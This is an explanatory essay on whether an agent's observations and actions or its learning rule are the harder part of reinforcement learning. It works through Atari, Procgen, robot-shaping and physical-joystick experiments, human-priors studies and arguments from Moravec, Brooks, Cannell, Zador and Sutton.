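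The timeline is weaker evidence than it looks. There were no animals for most of those 3.5 billion years, so eyes and legs can't have been evolving for that long. The 550 million years since the first vertebrates are a fairer estimate, though still about 220 times as long as humans have existed. But a step that took a long time to happen wasn't necessarily difficult. Natural selection has no goal, and for most of that time the benefits of reasoning may not have outweighed its drawbacks.

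Brooks considers another explanation, that symbols may have been the key invention and AI researchers could start there and skip the earlier stages. He rejects it because robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his own. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, replied that well-tuned perception can support a startling amount of intelligent activity, but that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts.

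Language models are stronger evidence against Brooks than the robots of 1990 were in his favour. They learned a good deal of reasoning from text, without bodies, but still had difficulty using a computer with a mouse. This fits Moravec's observation about which tasks are hard for machines, but not Brooks's view that physical skill has to come first. A defender of Brooks could say that people with bodies wrote the text, so physical experience was necessary even though the models didn't need to have it themselves.

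Another explanation of Moravec's paradox depends on computing power rather than elapsed time. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* points out that people do arithmetic very inefficiently, using tens of billions of neurons from the vision and motor systems to handle about one digit a second. If the brain consisted of 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would be a million times faster than an early computer. Arithmetic therefore made early computers look much more powerful than they were, while vision made them look weak, because they needed hours for serious analysis of a single image. *ripples and puddles* calls it "preposterous" to think their hardware was sufficient for sensing, since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

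On this account, perception was hard mainly because it needs so much computation, which doesn't imply that the interface is hard to design. The learning rule still matters, because an agent may learn to see. A camera supplies an observation, but DQN's learning rule has to train the agent to recognise a ball in it. If most of evolution's time went into vision, it may have gone into a problem that engineers now leave to learning.

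### A genome too small to list the brain's connections

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would take about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome. Much of the genome is also needed for other organs and basic cell functions.

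In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell infers that the brain must acquire most of its abilities by general learning. A genome can specify each connection in a brain with a thousand neurons or fewer. For a larger brain, he argues, it has to describe modules built from repeating patterns, and experience determines what each module does. The only innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits.

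Cannell's best evidence is an experiment in which researchers redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That area developed the edge detectors typical of visual areas and could support sight, though less well than a normal visual area. Some blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes also use "visual" areas of the brain to process these sounds. But Cannell acknowledges that the same modules appear in the same places in nearly every brain, which seems to favour innate specialisation.

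In "A Critique of Pure Learning" (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from the same limit on the genome but concludes instead that evolution supplied much of the ability that AI researchers expect a learning rule to produce. Spiders can hunt when they hatch, and a foal can walk within hours of birth, so neither has had time to learn much. Zador argues that evolution compressed useful wiring into rules for growing a brain. Animals learn quickly because that wiring prepares them for what they need to learn.

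The size of the genome can't settle this disagreement. At 750 megabytes, the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it could hold about a hundred trained Atari players the size of the 2015 DQN network, which has about 1.7 million parameters and takes up roughly 7 megabytes. Evolution could therefore have supplied a great deal of knowledge along with a general learning rule.

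Cannell and Zador both allow that the learning rule could be fairly small. Cannell expects most of the rest to come from experience, while Zador expects much of it to come from innate wiring, which is a form of prior knowledge. Neither shows that observations and actions are the hard part, although an animal's innate wiring suits the senses and muscles it is born with.

### A few lines of code

Engineers can see directly how short a learning rule is. In its original form, which stores a separate estimate for each situation and action, Q-learning takes one line:

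Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The arrow means "replace with", and α is a small number that controls how far the estimate moves. The other symbols have the same meanings as in DQN's loss. A policy gradient, the other common kind of rule, is about as short. It makes an action more likely if the return was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

Writers on AI forums have argued that the choice between these two rules matters little. Both can train the same large neural network, which could in principle represent any policy, and both give it similar feedback. One reply is that Q-learning trains the network to reproduce a single estimate of future value, which may make it less likely to represent several explanations of what is happening. These arguments are about what a network could learn and don't address how much experience it would need.

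Details of the algorithm can matter a great deal. Rainbow's improvements nearly tripled DQN's median score with the same screens and actions. Veness and colleagues compared their planner with a simpler one that used the same learned model and number of simulated futures. The two planners earned identical or nearly identical average rewards per step in most of the eight tasks. But in a version of the tiger task where the agent also had to stand up before opening a door, the simpler planner averaged −0.97, compared with 3.97 for theirs. A researcher who had tested only the other seven tasks could easily have concluded that the choice of planner was unimportant.

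Another forum argument is that the most general agent would need only a few hundred lines of code, whereas recognising objects, using language or understanding a joke is extremely hard to program. The few hundred lines describe something like AIXI, so this argument also assumes unlimited computation. Vision is hard to program by hand, but that doesn't mean it is hard to learn. DQN learned to play Atari games without its designers describing a submarine or a ball.

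Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) traces the engineering argument through earlier AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs, but general methods that could use more computation did better in the long run. Sutton names search and learning as the two most important of these methods. He concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to program by hand, so designers should build in only methods that can discover that complexity.

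This supports the idea that the part people write should be small. It gives less support to the claim that perception and action deserve most of the effort, because Sutton's answer to a hard perception problem is more learning and more computation. Many of DQN's simplifications, such as stacking four frames, build in the kind of human knowledge he would like agents to do without. The essay also doesn't settle whether researchers already have good enough methods, and Sutton treats that question as unsettled in his own work.

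### Does short mean easy?

A short learning rule can still be hard to find. All four arguments are tempting because we tend to assume that a short solution is an easy one. Cannell says that solutions with little code are exponentially easier to find than longer ones, which is true of blind search, since each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. But even a 200-bit program, as long as 25 characters of text, is one of about 10⁶⁰ programs of that size. Testing a learning rule is also slow, because someone has to train an agent with it. The 2015 DQN agents needed 38 days' worth of play for each game.

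A short learning rule can remain unreliable for decades because another short piece is missing, even though people don't search for that piece blindly. Q-learning was about twenty years old when DQN made it work well with a deep network. Two of DQN's main additions, the replay memory and the target network, can each be explained in a sentence. Faster computers also helped, so the difficulty of the ideas doesn't explain the whole delay.

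A rule can also be easy to write but take a great deal of computation to run. To look four steps ahead in the simplified Pacman, a program following AIXI's equation literally would have to consider every combination of 4 actions, 2¹⁶ possible observations and up to 2⁸ rewards at each step, which makes as many as 2¹⁰⁴ futures, or about 2 × 10³¹. Veness and colleagues' agent sampled 500. Hutter also designed a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, but at every step it runs all programs below the length limit. With a limit of 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ programs per step.

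Making such a rule practical to run usually takes more code and more assumptions. The prediction trees in the Pacman agent are much faster than a search through all programs, but they work badly if what happens next can't be predicted from patterns in the last few dozen bits. The agent also didn't have enough computing power to calculate when exploration was worthwhile, as AIXI would, so its designers had to add random actions.

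Legg and Hutter suggest measuring a problem's difficulty by the complexity of its simplest good solution. This is a useful definition of one kind of difficulty, but it doesn't count the time needed to find or run the solution. Chess is easy by this definition, because a short program could play it perfectly by trying every possible continuation, although no computer could finish the calculation.

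## How much of playing a game is seeing it?

In simple video games, seeing is a fairly small part of playing if it only means turning pixels into a usable description of the screen, such as a yellow patch that has moved left. But perception can also include dividing the scene into objects, such as a ball and two paddles, and knowing what those objects do, for example that keys open doors and spikes kill. Experiments that separate these abilities suggest that knowing what objects do is the largest part. An agent has to start with that knowledge or learn it from experience, since a better camera doesn't supply it.

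### Hand-written features against DQN

DQN learns its own visual filters. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) tests how much that contributes by training a linear learner on a fixed set of hand-written visual features. It identifies three assumptions in the design of DQN's network and adds them to the features one at a time, using the same learning rule (Sarsa) throughout.

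They began with features that record which colours appear in which part of the screen. They then added relative position, so that a feature could represent "a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one" anywhere on the screen. Next they added movement by comparing the current screen with the one five frames earlier. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs, a crude form of object detection. The table gives average scores after 200 million frames, with DQN's published scores for comparison.

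| Game | Relative position | With movement | With movement and blobs | DQN (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Freeway | 23.8 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Enduro | 35 | 208 | 257 | 302 |
| Breakout | 7 | 15 | 47 | 401 |
| Q*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 | 10,596 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 | 1,976 |
| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 | 6,012 |

The three linear learners differ only in how they describe the screen, so the differences in their scores come from those descriptions. Adding movement to the description raised the average score in 40 of 49 games. Adding blobs helped less consistently, and in Asterix the blobs may have merged separate objects.

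The comparison with DQN is harder to interpret. DQN's designers published one run per game and reported the best network from any point in that run. Liang and colleagues ran their linear learner 24 times per game. Their middle run beat DQN in 21 of the 49 games. Their best run beat it in 32, but comparing the best of 24 runs with a single run favours the linear learner. They judge the two methods competitive, with DQN probably slightly ahead.

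The averages don't show that each method far outscores the other in some games. The linear learner scored 3,390 in Frostbite, where DQN scored 328, but only 1,228 in Star Gunner, where DQN scored 57,997. DQN tends to do better in shooting games and in games that require a view of the whole screen, which the linear learner's features, based on pairs of blobs, can't represent well.

One set of hand-written features can therefore replace much of DQN's learned vision in many games. An agent using these features also needed far less computation, making at least 56 decisions a second on an ordinary processor, compared with about 5 for DQN. But the features rely on a person's knowledge that early video games draw objects as patches of a single colour, so they would be much less useful for photographs.

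### Networks of 6 to 18 neurons

Liang and colleagues' learner had millions of possible features, so it doesn't show how complicated the decisions are. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) uses separate programs for seeing and deciding.

The first program compresses the screen using a dictionary of image fragments. It finds the fragment most like the screen, subtracts it, then repeats this a few times with what remains. If too much of an image remains unexplained during training, the program adds the remainder to the dictionary as a new fragment. In Q*bert, one fragment shows the background, and others show lit cubes, the player's character and an enemy. The program learns these fragments without receiving the score.

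The second program is a neural network that receives one yes-or-no answer per fragment. It has one neuron for each available action and no hidden layers. Even with 18 neurons, it has only about 3,000 connections, compared with about 436,000 in a network that OpenAI trained with a similar method. An evolutionary algorithm tries variants of the network and shifts its search towards those that score best.

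| Game | Neurons | Tiny network | HyperNEAT | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 6 | 325 | 3,590 | 1,167 |
| Fishing Derby | 18 | −10 | −49 | −49 |
| Frostbite | 18 | 300 | 2,260 | 370 |
| Kangaroo | 18 | 1,200 | 800 | 11,200 |
| Name This Game | 6 | 920 | 6,742 | 4,503 |
| Phoenix | 8 | 4,600 | 1,762 | 4,041 |
| Q*bert | 6 | 1,250 | 695 | 148 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 320 | 716 | 1,390 |
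| Space Invaders | 6 | 830 | 1,251 | 679 |
| Time Pilot | 10 | 4,600 | 7,340 | 4,970 |

The tiny network scored higher than each of these two methods, which also use evolution, in four games and lower in six. A third method scored 1,350 in Q*bert, which left the tiny network with the best result only in Fishing Derby and Phoenix. Liang and colleagues list DQN's published scores for nine of the games, and all nine are higher than the tiny network's.

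Cuccu and colleagues stopped every game after 200 decisions, or about 17 seconds of play, to save computing time. This lowered most scores, though it may have helped in Fishing Derby, where a losing player had less time to fall behind. The experiment shows that a very simple policy can play the opening of some games once another program has described the screen, but not that a policy for the whole game would be equally simple, or how hard one would be to find.

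### Measuring two kinds of difficulty

*Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games* (Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Learning Challenge Diagnosticator, a tool for measuring how hard a game is to see and how hard it is to learn from reward. The study used Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program, so an agent can face levels it has never played. The agents trained with PPO on 500 levels of each game for 200 million steps.

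To measure the perceptual demand, they trained agents on three versions of the picture: the ordinary image, a mask that separates objects from the background, and a mask that also labels each kind of object, such as player, enemy or lava. A is the area under an agent's learning curve on new levels, which is larger if the agent learns quickly or ends up playing well. The demand is the average, over the two masks, of:

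(A with the mask − A with the ordinary image) / A with the ordinary image

To measure the demand of learning from reward, they gave every agent the labelled mask and delivered each reward only with probability p, multiplied by 1/p. At p = 0.25, an event worth 1 point gives 4 points a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The best policy stays the same, but the agent gets less frequent feedback. The demand is the average change in A as p falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

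| | Easier to learn from reward | Harder to learn from reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to see** | Bossfight, Chaser, Fruitbot, Heist, Jumper, Miner | Bigfish, Leaper |
| **Harder to see** | Caveflyer, Climber, Coinrun, Dodgeball, Ninja, Plunder, Starpilot | Maze |

Perception isn't necessarily the larger problem, even though eight games are hard to see and only three are hard to learn from reward. Govindarajan and colleagues rescaled each measure so that the lowest game scores 0 and the highest scores 1. A game is therefore hard only relative to the other games, and the two scales don't share a unit. The reward measure also covers only infrequent rewards, not planning or memory. Besides helping an agent see, the labelled masks identify which things belong to the same kind.

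The researchers then tested whether the right remedy helped the right games. For perception, they trained a network to predict how the picture would move from one frame to the next. It learned to pick out object-like shapes without any reward. They tested it on the seven games with steady motion:

| Game | Perceptual demand | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Climber | Harder | +3,365% |
| Dodgeball | Harder | +71% |
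| Starpilot | Harder | +29% |
| Bigfish | Easier | +38% |
| Chaser | Easier | +8% |
| Bossfight | Easier | −40% |
| Leaper | Easier | −118% |

The remedy mostly helped where the tool predicted it would. The figure for Climber is probably huge because the original agent scored close to zero. Leaper requires an agent to recognise colours, which the new network doesn't preserve. Features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, did not help. The agents apparently benefited more from having the image divided into objects than from a general ability to recognise pictures.

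For the games that were hard to learn from reward, the researchers added rewards for intermediate steps, such as reaching a new lane in Leaper. This improved results in Leaper and Maze, and also in Heist, which the tool had placed in the easier group.

Govindarajan and colleagues also combined labelled masks with PPG, a newer learning algorithm. In 6 of the 16 games, the two together improved performance by more than the sum of their separate gains. In those games, the benefit of better vision depends on the learning rule, so no single figure describes how much of the difficulty is perception.

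### What object detection adds

Recent work finds real benefits from giving an agent a scene already divided into objects. But these benefits fall well short of the quick learning and ability to cope with changes to the game that we should expect if dividing the scene were most of the problem.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) used PPO to train agents on Atari games with everything on the screen hidden except the objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents that saw the full screen averaged 3,174 points, while those that saw only the objects averaged 5,880, even though they couldn't see the maze walls. Hiding the rest of the screen also made agents less sensitive to colour changes, but it helped much less when the rules changed, for example when the cars in Freeway behaved differently.

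The most informative result comes from the version of Pong in which the opponent sometimes stands still. Every agent had scored a perfect 21 in the normal game:

| What the agent receives | Score when the opponent stands still |
|---|---|
| Ordinary grey screens | −4 |
| Screens showing only the objects | 20 |
| A list of the objects' positions and other properties | −21 |

The agent with the list had the most explicit information about the objects but lost every point. The list included the ball's position, but the agent had probably learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead, as SCoBots had. Blüml and colleagues think the masked screens helped because a convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and the ball is the object that touches the paddle. This focus on neighbouring pixels acts as a useful assumption about how objects affect each other, but it didn't help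 consistently in other games.

Removing the background can also remove information the agent needs. In River Raid, agents that saw only objects did as well as the others on the normal river, scoring about 7,900. On a river with a different shape, they scored only about 2,900, while agents that saw the full screen still scored about 6,700. The objects-only agents couldn't see the banks, so they had probably learned the usual course of the river.

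*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether object detection helps when an agent has only the two hours of play that the Atari 100k benchmark allows. A person marked the important objects in typically 6 to 12 frames, and a pretrained network then tracked them. The mean score rose from 114% to 135% of the human reference, but the median rose only from 42.5% to 43.8%. Almost all the benefit was in the 13 games where the network could reliably find every relevant object, and the mean in those games rose from 148% to 186%.

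In Seaquest, one of those 13 games, the score rose from 557 to 712, against a human reference of 42,055. Reliable object detection closed almost none of the gap. An agent may locate the submarine and the swimmers exactly and still not have learned that the submarine has to surface for air.

Object detection probably matters more in games with richer graphics. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents on boss fights in Hollow Knight, a detailed modern action game. The original agent's model of the game reproduced the scenery well but left out the player and the boss. With object features, the agent learned faster in most of the fights.

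Pretrained vision can also let an agent perform almost as well as it would with perfect information. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025), an agent working from images roughly matched one that received the true state in simulated control tasks after 100,000 steps. The two agents used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes pretrained features that speed up learning, but also cites evidence that they don't help agents that learn a model of their environment.

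### People in a disguised game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how people play a game when they can't use some of what they know. They designed a game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They then changed how the game looked without changing the route or the reward. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

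| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
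| Disguised empty space, and platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All object knowledge hidden | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

People could see the screen in every version, but in the altered ones they could no longer tell what things were for. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. When all the clues were gone, people moved almost at random, and many gave up before finishing.

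The decoys hurt performance more than the plain blocks alone, so Dubey and colleagues ranked the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring above knowledge of particular objects. This idea lies somewhere between seeing objects and knowing what they do. The decoys make it harder to know which blocks to visit, though the blocks are no harder to see. The ranking also matches the order in which infants learn. They have a basic notion of objects at two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months.

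The different kinds of knowledge can partly replace one another. If the delays from hiding each kind separately simply added up, people would have needed about 13.5 minutes when everything was hidden, but they needed 20. A player who doesn't recognise a ladder can still notice that it looks like the last thing they climbed, unless that resemblance is hidden too.

People might also have slowed down because a disguised game is harder to process as an image. To test this, the researchers ran a curiosity-driven learning agent on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the identity of objects, adding decoys or disguising empty space did not significantly affect the agent. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many steps, probably because a convolutional network processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears.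 The results cover only runs in which the agent succeeded, but they support the view that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew, not because the images were more complex.

Visual knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference between people and the agent. In an earlier small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million. If people pressed keys at the same rate for the 20 minutes the fully disguised game took, they would make roughly 60,000 presses, still far fewer than 4 million, even though that game was larger. People still knew about gravity and arrow keys, although turning the undisguised game on its side or reversing its keys raised the time only to about three minutes. They may also have had better memory or a better learning rule. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

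Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Language models and games

Language models learn about keys, doors and ladders from human text. If they play badly from pixels but well from a text description, that would suggest seeing is their main problem. *Frog Soup* (2025) applies this idea to Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. It gives the models a list of objects and their positions so that weak vision doesn't limit how well they play.

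Replacing the screen with text changes the task, though. The lists in *Frog Soup* leave out the boundary between road and river, the frog's five homes, the time and the score. A model could play badly because it lacks this information, or well because another program has already divided the scene into objects.

Models that play from pixels still had serious difficulties in 2025. *Pixels to Play* (2025) reports that the best vision-language models of the time, which accept both images and text, struggled to finish the first level of Quake, a shooter from 1996. They struggled even without limits on cost or response time, so slow reactions can't be the whole explanation. *VideoGameBench* (2025) likewise calls complete, real-time games an open challenge for such models. Neither result shows how much of the difficulty lies in seeing. Quake, for example, also requires a player to navigate in three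 dimensions and remember where they have been.

Training may also improve perception and reasoning together. *G1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model on visual games and found initial evidence that each ability improved the other. A model that understands a game better is better at picking out relevant details, so testing its perception before training may underestimate how well it could perceive the game afterwards.

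## What happens when the observations or actions change and the learning rule stays?

Changing the observations or actions can make a learning rule that performed well fail completely. Experiments with simulated robots, a real joystick and puzzle games support this. But changes to the reward, or to how much the agent can remember, sometimes matter just as much, and new observations or actions can also change which learning rule works best.

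### Five correct actions by chance

Suppose an agent has no prior knowledge, acts at random, and receives a reward only after five correct actions in a row. If exactly one action is correct at each step, its chance of success depends on how many it has to choose from:

| What the agent chooses from | Options per step | Chance of five correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Atari joystick actions | 18 | 1 in 1.9 million |
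| Buttons, if the agent sees 20 of them on a screen | 20 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Single pixels on a 1280 by 720 screen | 921,600 | 1 in 6.6 × 10²⁹ |

At a million attempts per second, the agent would typically find the reward within a few seconds using the joystick or the buttons. With single pixels it would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ years, more than a million times the age of the universe.

The figure for pixels overstates the difficulty, because a button covers many pixels. If the correct button measures 100 by 30 pixels, a random click hits it about once in 307 tries, and the chance of five hits in a row is about 1 in 2.7 trillion. That is still about 850,000 times less likely than picking the correct button five times in a row from a set of 20.

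With the same screen and mouse, an agent that can recognise the 20 buttons on the screen can choose among those instead of among all the pixels. Perception therefore sets the effective size of the action space, meaning the number of options the agent treats as different. The ability to recognise buttons could come from a program that lists them, from prior knowledge, or from a learning rule that has trained the agent to do it, so the calculation doesn't show which part of the agent has to supply it.

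The reward matters too. If every correct step earned a reward, the agent could find the steps one at a time, which would take about 90 tries with the joystick, 100 with the buttons and 4.6 million with single pixels. Seeing the buttons would still save a lot of time, but the agent could succeed without seeing them.

### One learning rule on three robots

Park and colleagues tested the effect of human design choices by removing them one at a time while keeping the same learning rule, PPO. The name stands for proximal policy optimization. It is a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one round of training. For each action it tries to increase:

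min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

A is the advantage, or how much better the return was than expected. ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common setting, and an action with a probability of 0.30 turns out better than expected. Raising its probability to 0.36 increases the value of the formula, but raising it further does not increase the value any more. This makes it harder for a few lucky attempts to ruin a policy that was working.

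PPO has trained walking robots, robot hands and racing drones, often with its default settings. According to Park and colleagues, this success depends on environment shaping, in which people redesign the observations, actions, rewards, starting states and episode endings until the rule works. They took three simulated robots from a popular set of tasks. AllegroHand is a hand that turns an object to a target position, Humanoid is a two-legged runner, and Anymal is a four-legged robot that follows commands about where and how fast to walk. For each part of the environment they defined an unshaped version that needs little or no human design:

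| Part | Shaped by people | Unshaped |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Target joint angles for AllegroHand and Anymal, rescaled torques for Humanoid | The network's outputs go straight to the motors as torques (turning forces) |
| Observations | A selection of useful quantities, such as speed measured from the robot's own point of view | Everything in the simulator's memory, in its original form |
| Reward | Frequent rewards for progress | A reward only for the real objective |
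| End of episode | Early, for example when the robot falls or drops the object | After a fixed time |
| Starting state and goal | Varied | Always the same |

One agent trained with everything shaped, and the others each trained with one part unshaped. All agents took the final test in a completely unshaped environment. Higher scores are better, and the scores for Anymal are negative, so its best scores are those closest to zero.

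| What the researchers removed | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Shaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Frequent rewards | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Early endings | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |

The results for Humanoid support the claim that the interface is the hard part. Its score fell to almost nothing with unshaped actions or observations, but it kept about 70% of its score without frequent rewards. The raw observations contained the simulator's entire state, but PPO failed because it couldn't use the information in that form.

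Removing shaped actions, by contrast, hurt AllegroHand the least. Its score fell by 44% without them, but fell to zero without frequent rewards, early endings or varied starting positions. Anymal did about equally badly without shaped actions, shaped observations, frequent rewards or varied goals.

Some human choices even lowered the score. When AllegroHand trained with a single goal, its score rose to 3.6 times the original. The unshaped test presumably also has one goal, which would favour a hand that had practised only that goal. But Anymal should then have benefited too, and training with a single goal greatly lowered its score. Park and colleagues write that early endings significantly help all three robots, although Anymal did slightly better without them.

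The experiment shows that PPO depends heavily on its environment, but it doesn't compare PPO with other learning rules, which might depend on the environment less. The table also gives only one score per condition and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so small differences like Anymal's may be due to chance.

### Shaping everything at once

The parts of an environment also affect one another. Park and colleagues examined what would happen if a designer improved the observations, then the actions, then the reward, and repeated this until no single change helped. For all three robots, this process could get stuck at a design worse than the best one. Escaping would have required changing at least two parts together, and sometimes four. A designer who tests one change at a time can therefore reject a good action space because it doesn't suit the current reward.

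Language models have the same difficulty when they design environments. Park and colleagues used Eureka, a method in which GPT-4 writes candidate designs as code, tests 16 at a time and improves on the best over five rounds. On Anymal, the human design scored 0.973 out of 1. GPT-4 roughly matched it when designing only the reward (0.986), only the observations (0.967) or only the actions (0.982). Its score fell to 0.536 when it designed the reward and actions together, and to 0.196 when it designed the reward and observations together. When it designed all three, it never produced working code. Newer models may do better than the 2024 model used in the experiment, but the model isn't the only reason that combining choices is hard.

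An automatic search can sometimes design a better training environment than a person can. In *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, Wolgast and Nieße (2025) trained agents to set the controls of a power grid cheaply without overloading it. They kept the learning algorithm and its settings fixed while a search program varied 15 features of the environment, including the observations, the reward and the training data. Its designs consistently beat a manual one on five test problems. This is further evidence that redesigning the environment can improve the results of the same learning rule, although here too the interface was only part of what changed.

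### Torques, target angles and game buttons

Robotics researchers have studied the action space more closely than most other parts of the interface. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) trained simulated figures to move with four kinds of action: torques, muscle activations, target joint angles and target joint speeds. Torques are the most general, because the other three all eventually produce torques. But target angles led to higher final reward with less practice than torques did, according to *Learning to Locomote* (2020).

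When the policy chooses a target angle, a simple controller turns it into a torque:

torque = k₁ · (target angle − current angle) − k₂ · current speed

The first part pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second slows it down. Park and colleagues print the code for a robot hand in which k₁ is 3 and k₂ is 0.1. If a finger joint is at rest at 0.2 radians and the target is 0.5, the torque is 0.9. If the joint then reaches 0.45 radians at 2 radians per second, the torque is −0.05, so the controller has begun to brake just before the target. A policy that outputs torques directly has to learn when to brake.

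Target angles also make random exploration more useful. Random torques largely cancel out and leave a limb trembling, while a random target angle moves it toward that angle. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that most work on four-legged robots now uses target angles, partly because of Peng and van de Panne's results. Some researchers let the policy choose where to put the feet instead, which speeds up learning, but joint control remains more common, mainly because it is more general.

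*Learning to Locomote* found that target angles often made early learning faster, but they helped far more when a figure had to imitate a recorded movement than when it had to learn to walk from scratch. In imitation, the recording already provides a good target for every joint at every moment, so the policy only has to make small corrections. Much of the benefit in those tasks therefore comes from prior knowledge of roughly what the movement should look like, which the action space makes easy to use.

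Video games offer a similar choice, because researchers can remove buttons that an agent doesn't need. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) point out in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers mostly do this by intuition. In their experiments, removing actions and replacing continuous controls with a few fixed settings sometimes determined whether the agent learned.

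But a larger action space isn't always a serious obstacle. In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), the programmer John Carmack describes a "surprisingly small impact" from giving Atari agents 18 actions instead of 4. The agents quickly settled on a few that worked. This is consistent with the calculation about five correct steps, because most Atari games give rewards early and often enough for an agent to find out which actions matter. Carmack also mentions that a modern game controller has billions of button combinations, and an agent can't try them all.

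How often an agent acts can matter as much as what it can do. Carmack found that Breakout agents play better when they can act 60 times a second but learn worse. At that speed, the agent can almost always correct an action with the next one, so the Q-values of different actions are nearly equal and small errors can reverse their order. The usual solution is to repeat each action for four frames, which makes learning easier but limits how precisely the agent can play.

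### Playing Atari with a camera and a joystick

Standard Atari software pauses the game while the agent chooses an action, then carries out the action at once. John Carmack, who helped create Doom and Quake, wanted to know what happens without the pause and the instant response. His company, Keen Technologies, built a system in which a camera films the screen and motors move a joystick.

A real game continues while the agent is processing the last picture. Carmack reports in his notes that established algorithms can make about 15 decisions a second on ordinary hardware, but some newer ones, designed to learn from less play, are orders of magnitude too slow. The agent's actions also arrive late. When the researchers added a delay, older DQN-style algorithms got gradually worse, faster in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the best recent algorithms failed badly, because they learn to predict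 the effect of an action as if the action happened immediately.

The change in timing therefore affected both the scores and the comparison between learning rules. A researcher who tests only in the standard software could choose an algorithm that fails on a real console. The notes don't include scores for these tests, so it isn't clear how large the effect was. Carmack says programmers could recover much of the lost performance by giving the algorithm the length of the delay, but he regards this as avoiding the problem.

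Reading the score was the trickiest part of the project. In software, the reward is a number, but a camera captures digits that may move, disappear or look different in every game. The team built several score readers and still worried that the readers would fail during the talk. It also had to drop some games because the score wasn't always visible. This perception problem affected the reward, which the learning rule needs to learn.

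The joystick also caused an unexpected problem. Moving it from one position to another can take it through a third, which made the agent fire sideways by accident in Atlantis. Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for the same talk, lists some things that were easier than expected. The image-processing networks tolerated a wide range of distortions, and the agents learned to play decently in a few hours.

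The team presented a more reliable version in August 2026. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that costs less than $1,000, including its screen, camera and other parts, for a builder who already has a computer to run the agent. A small device runs the games and solves the score problem by displaying printed-style square codes next to the picture. Codes at the corners show where the screen is, and two more at the side show whether the latest reward was 1, 0 or −1.

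Making the robot last took several rounds of repairs. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out and a plastic part on a motor broke. Once the team fixed these, the joystick began to wear out because the motors moved it too sharply. Gentler settings then caused surges of current that could mean restarting a motor by hand. The final version has what the researchers call a reflex. If the current gets too high, the motor stops where it is and switches off for a thousandth of a second, whatever the agent has told it to do.

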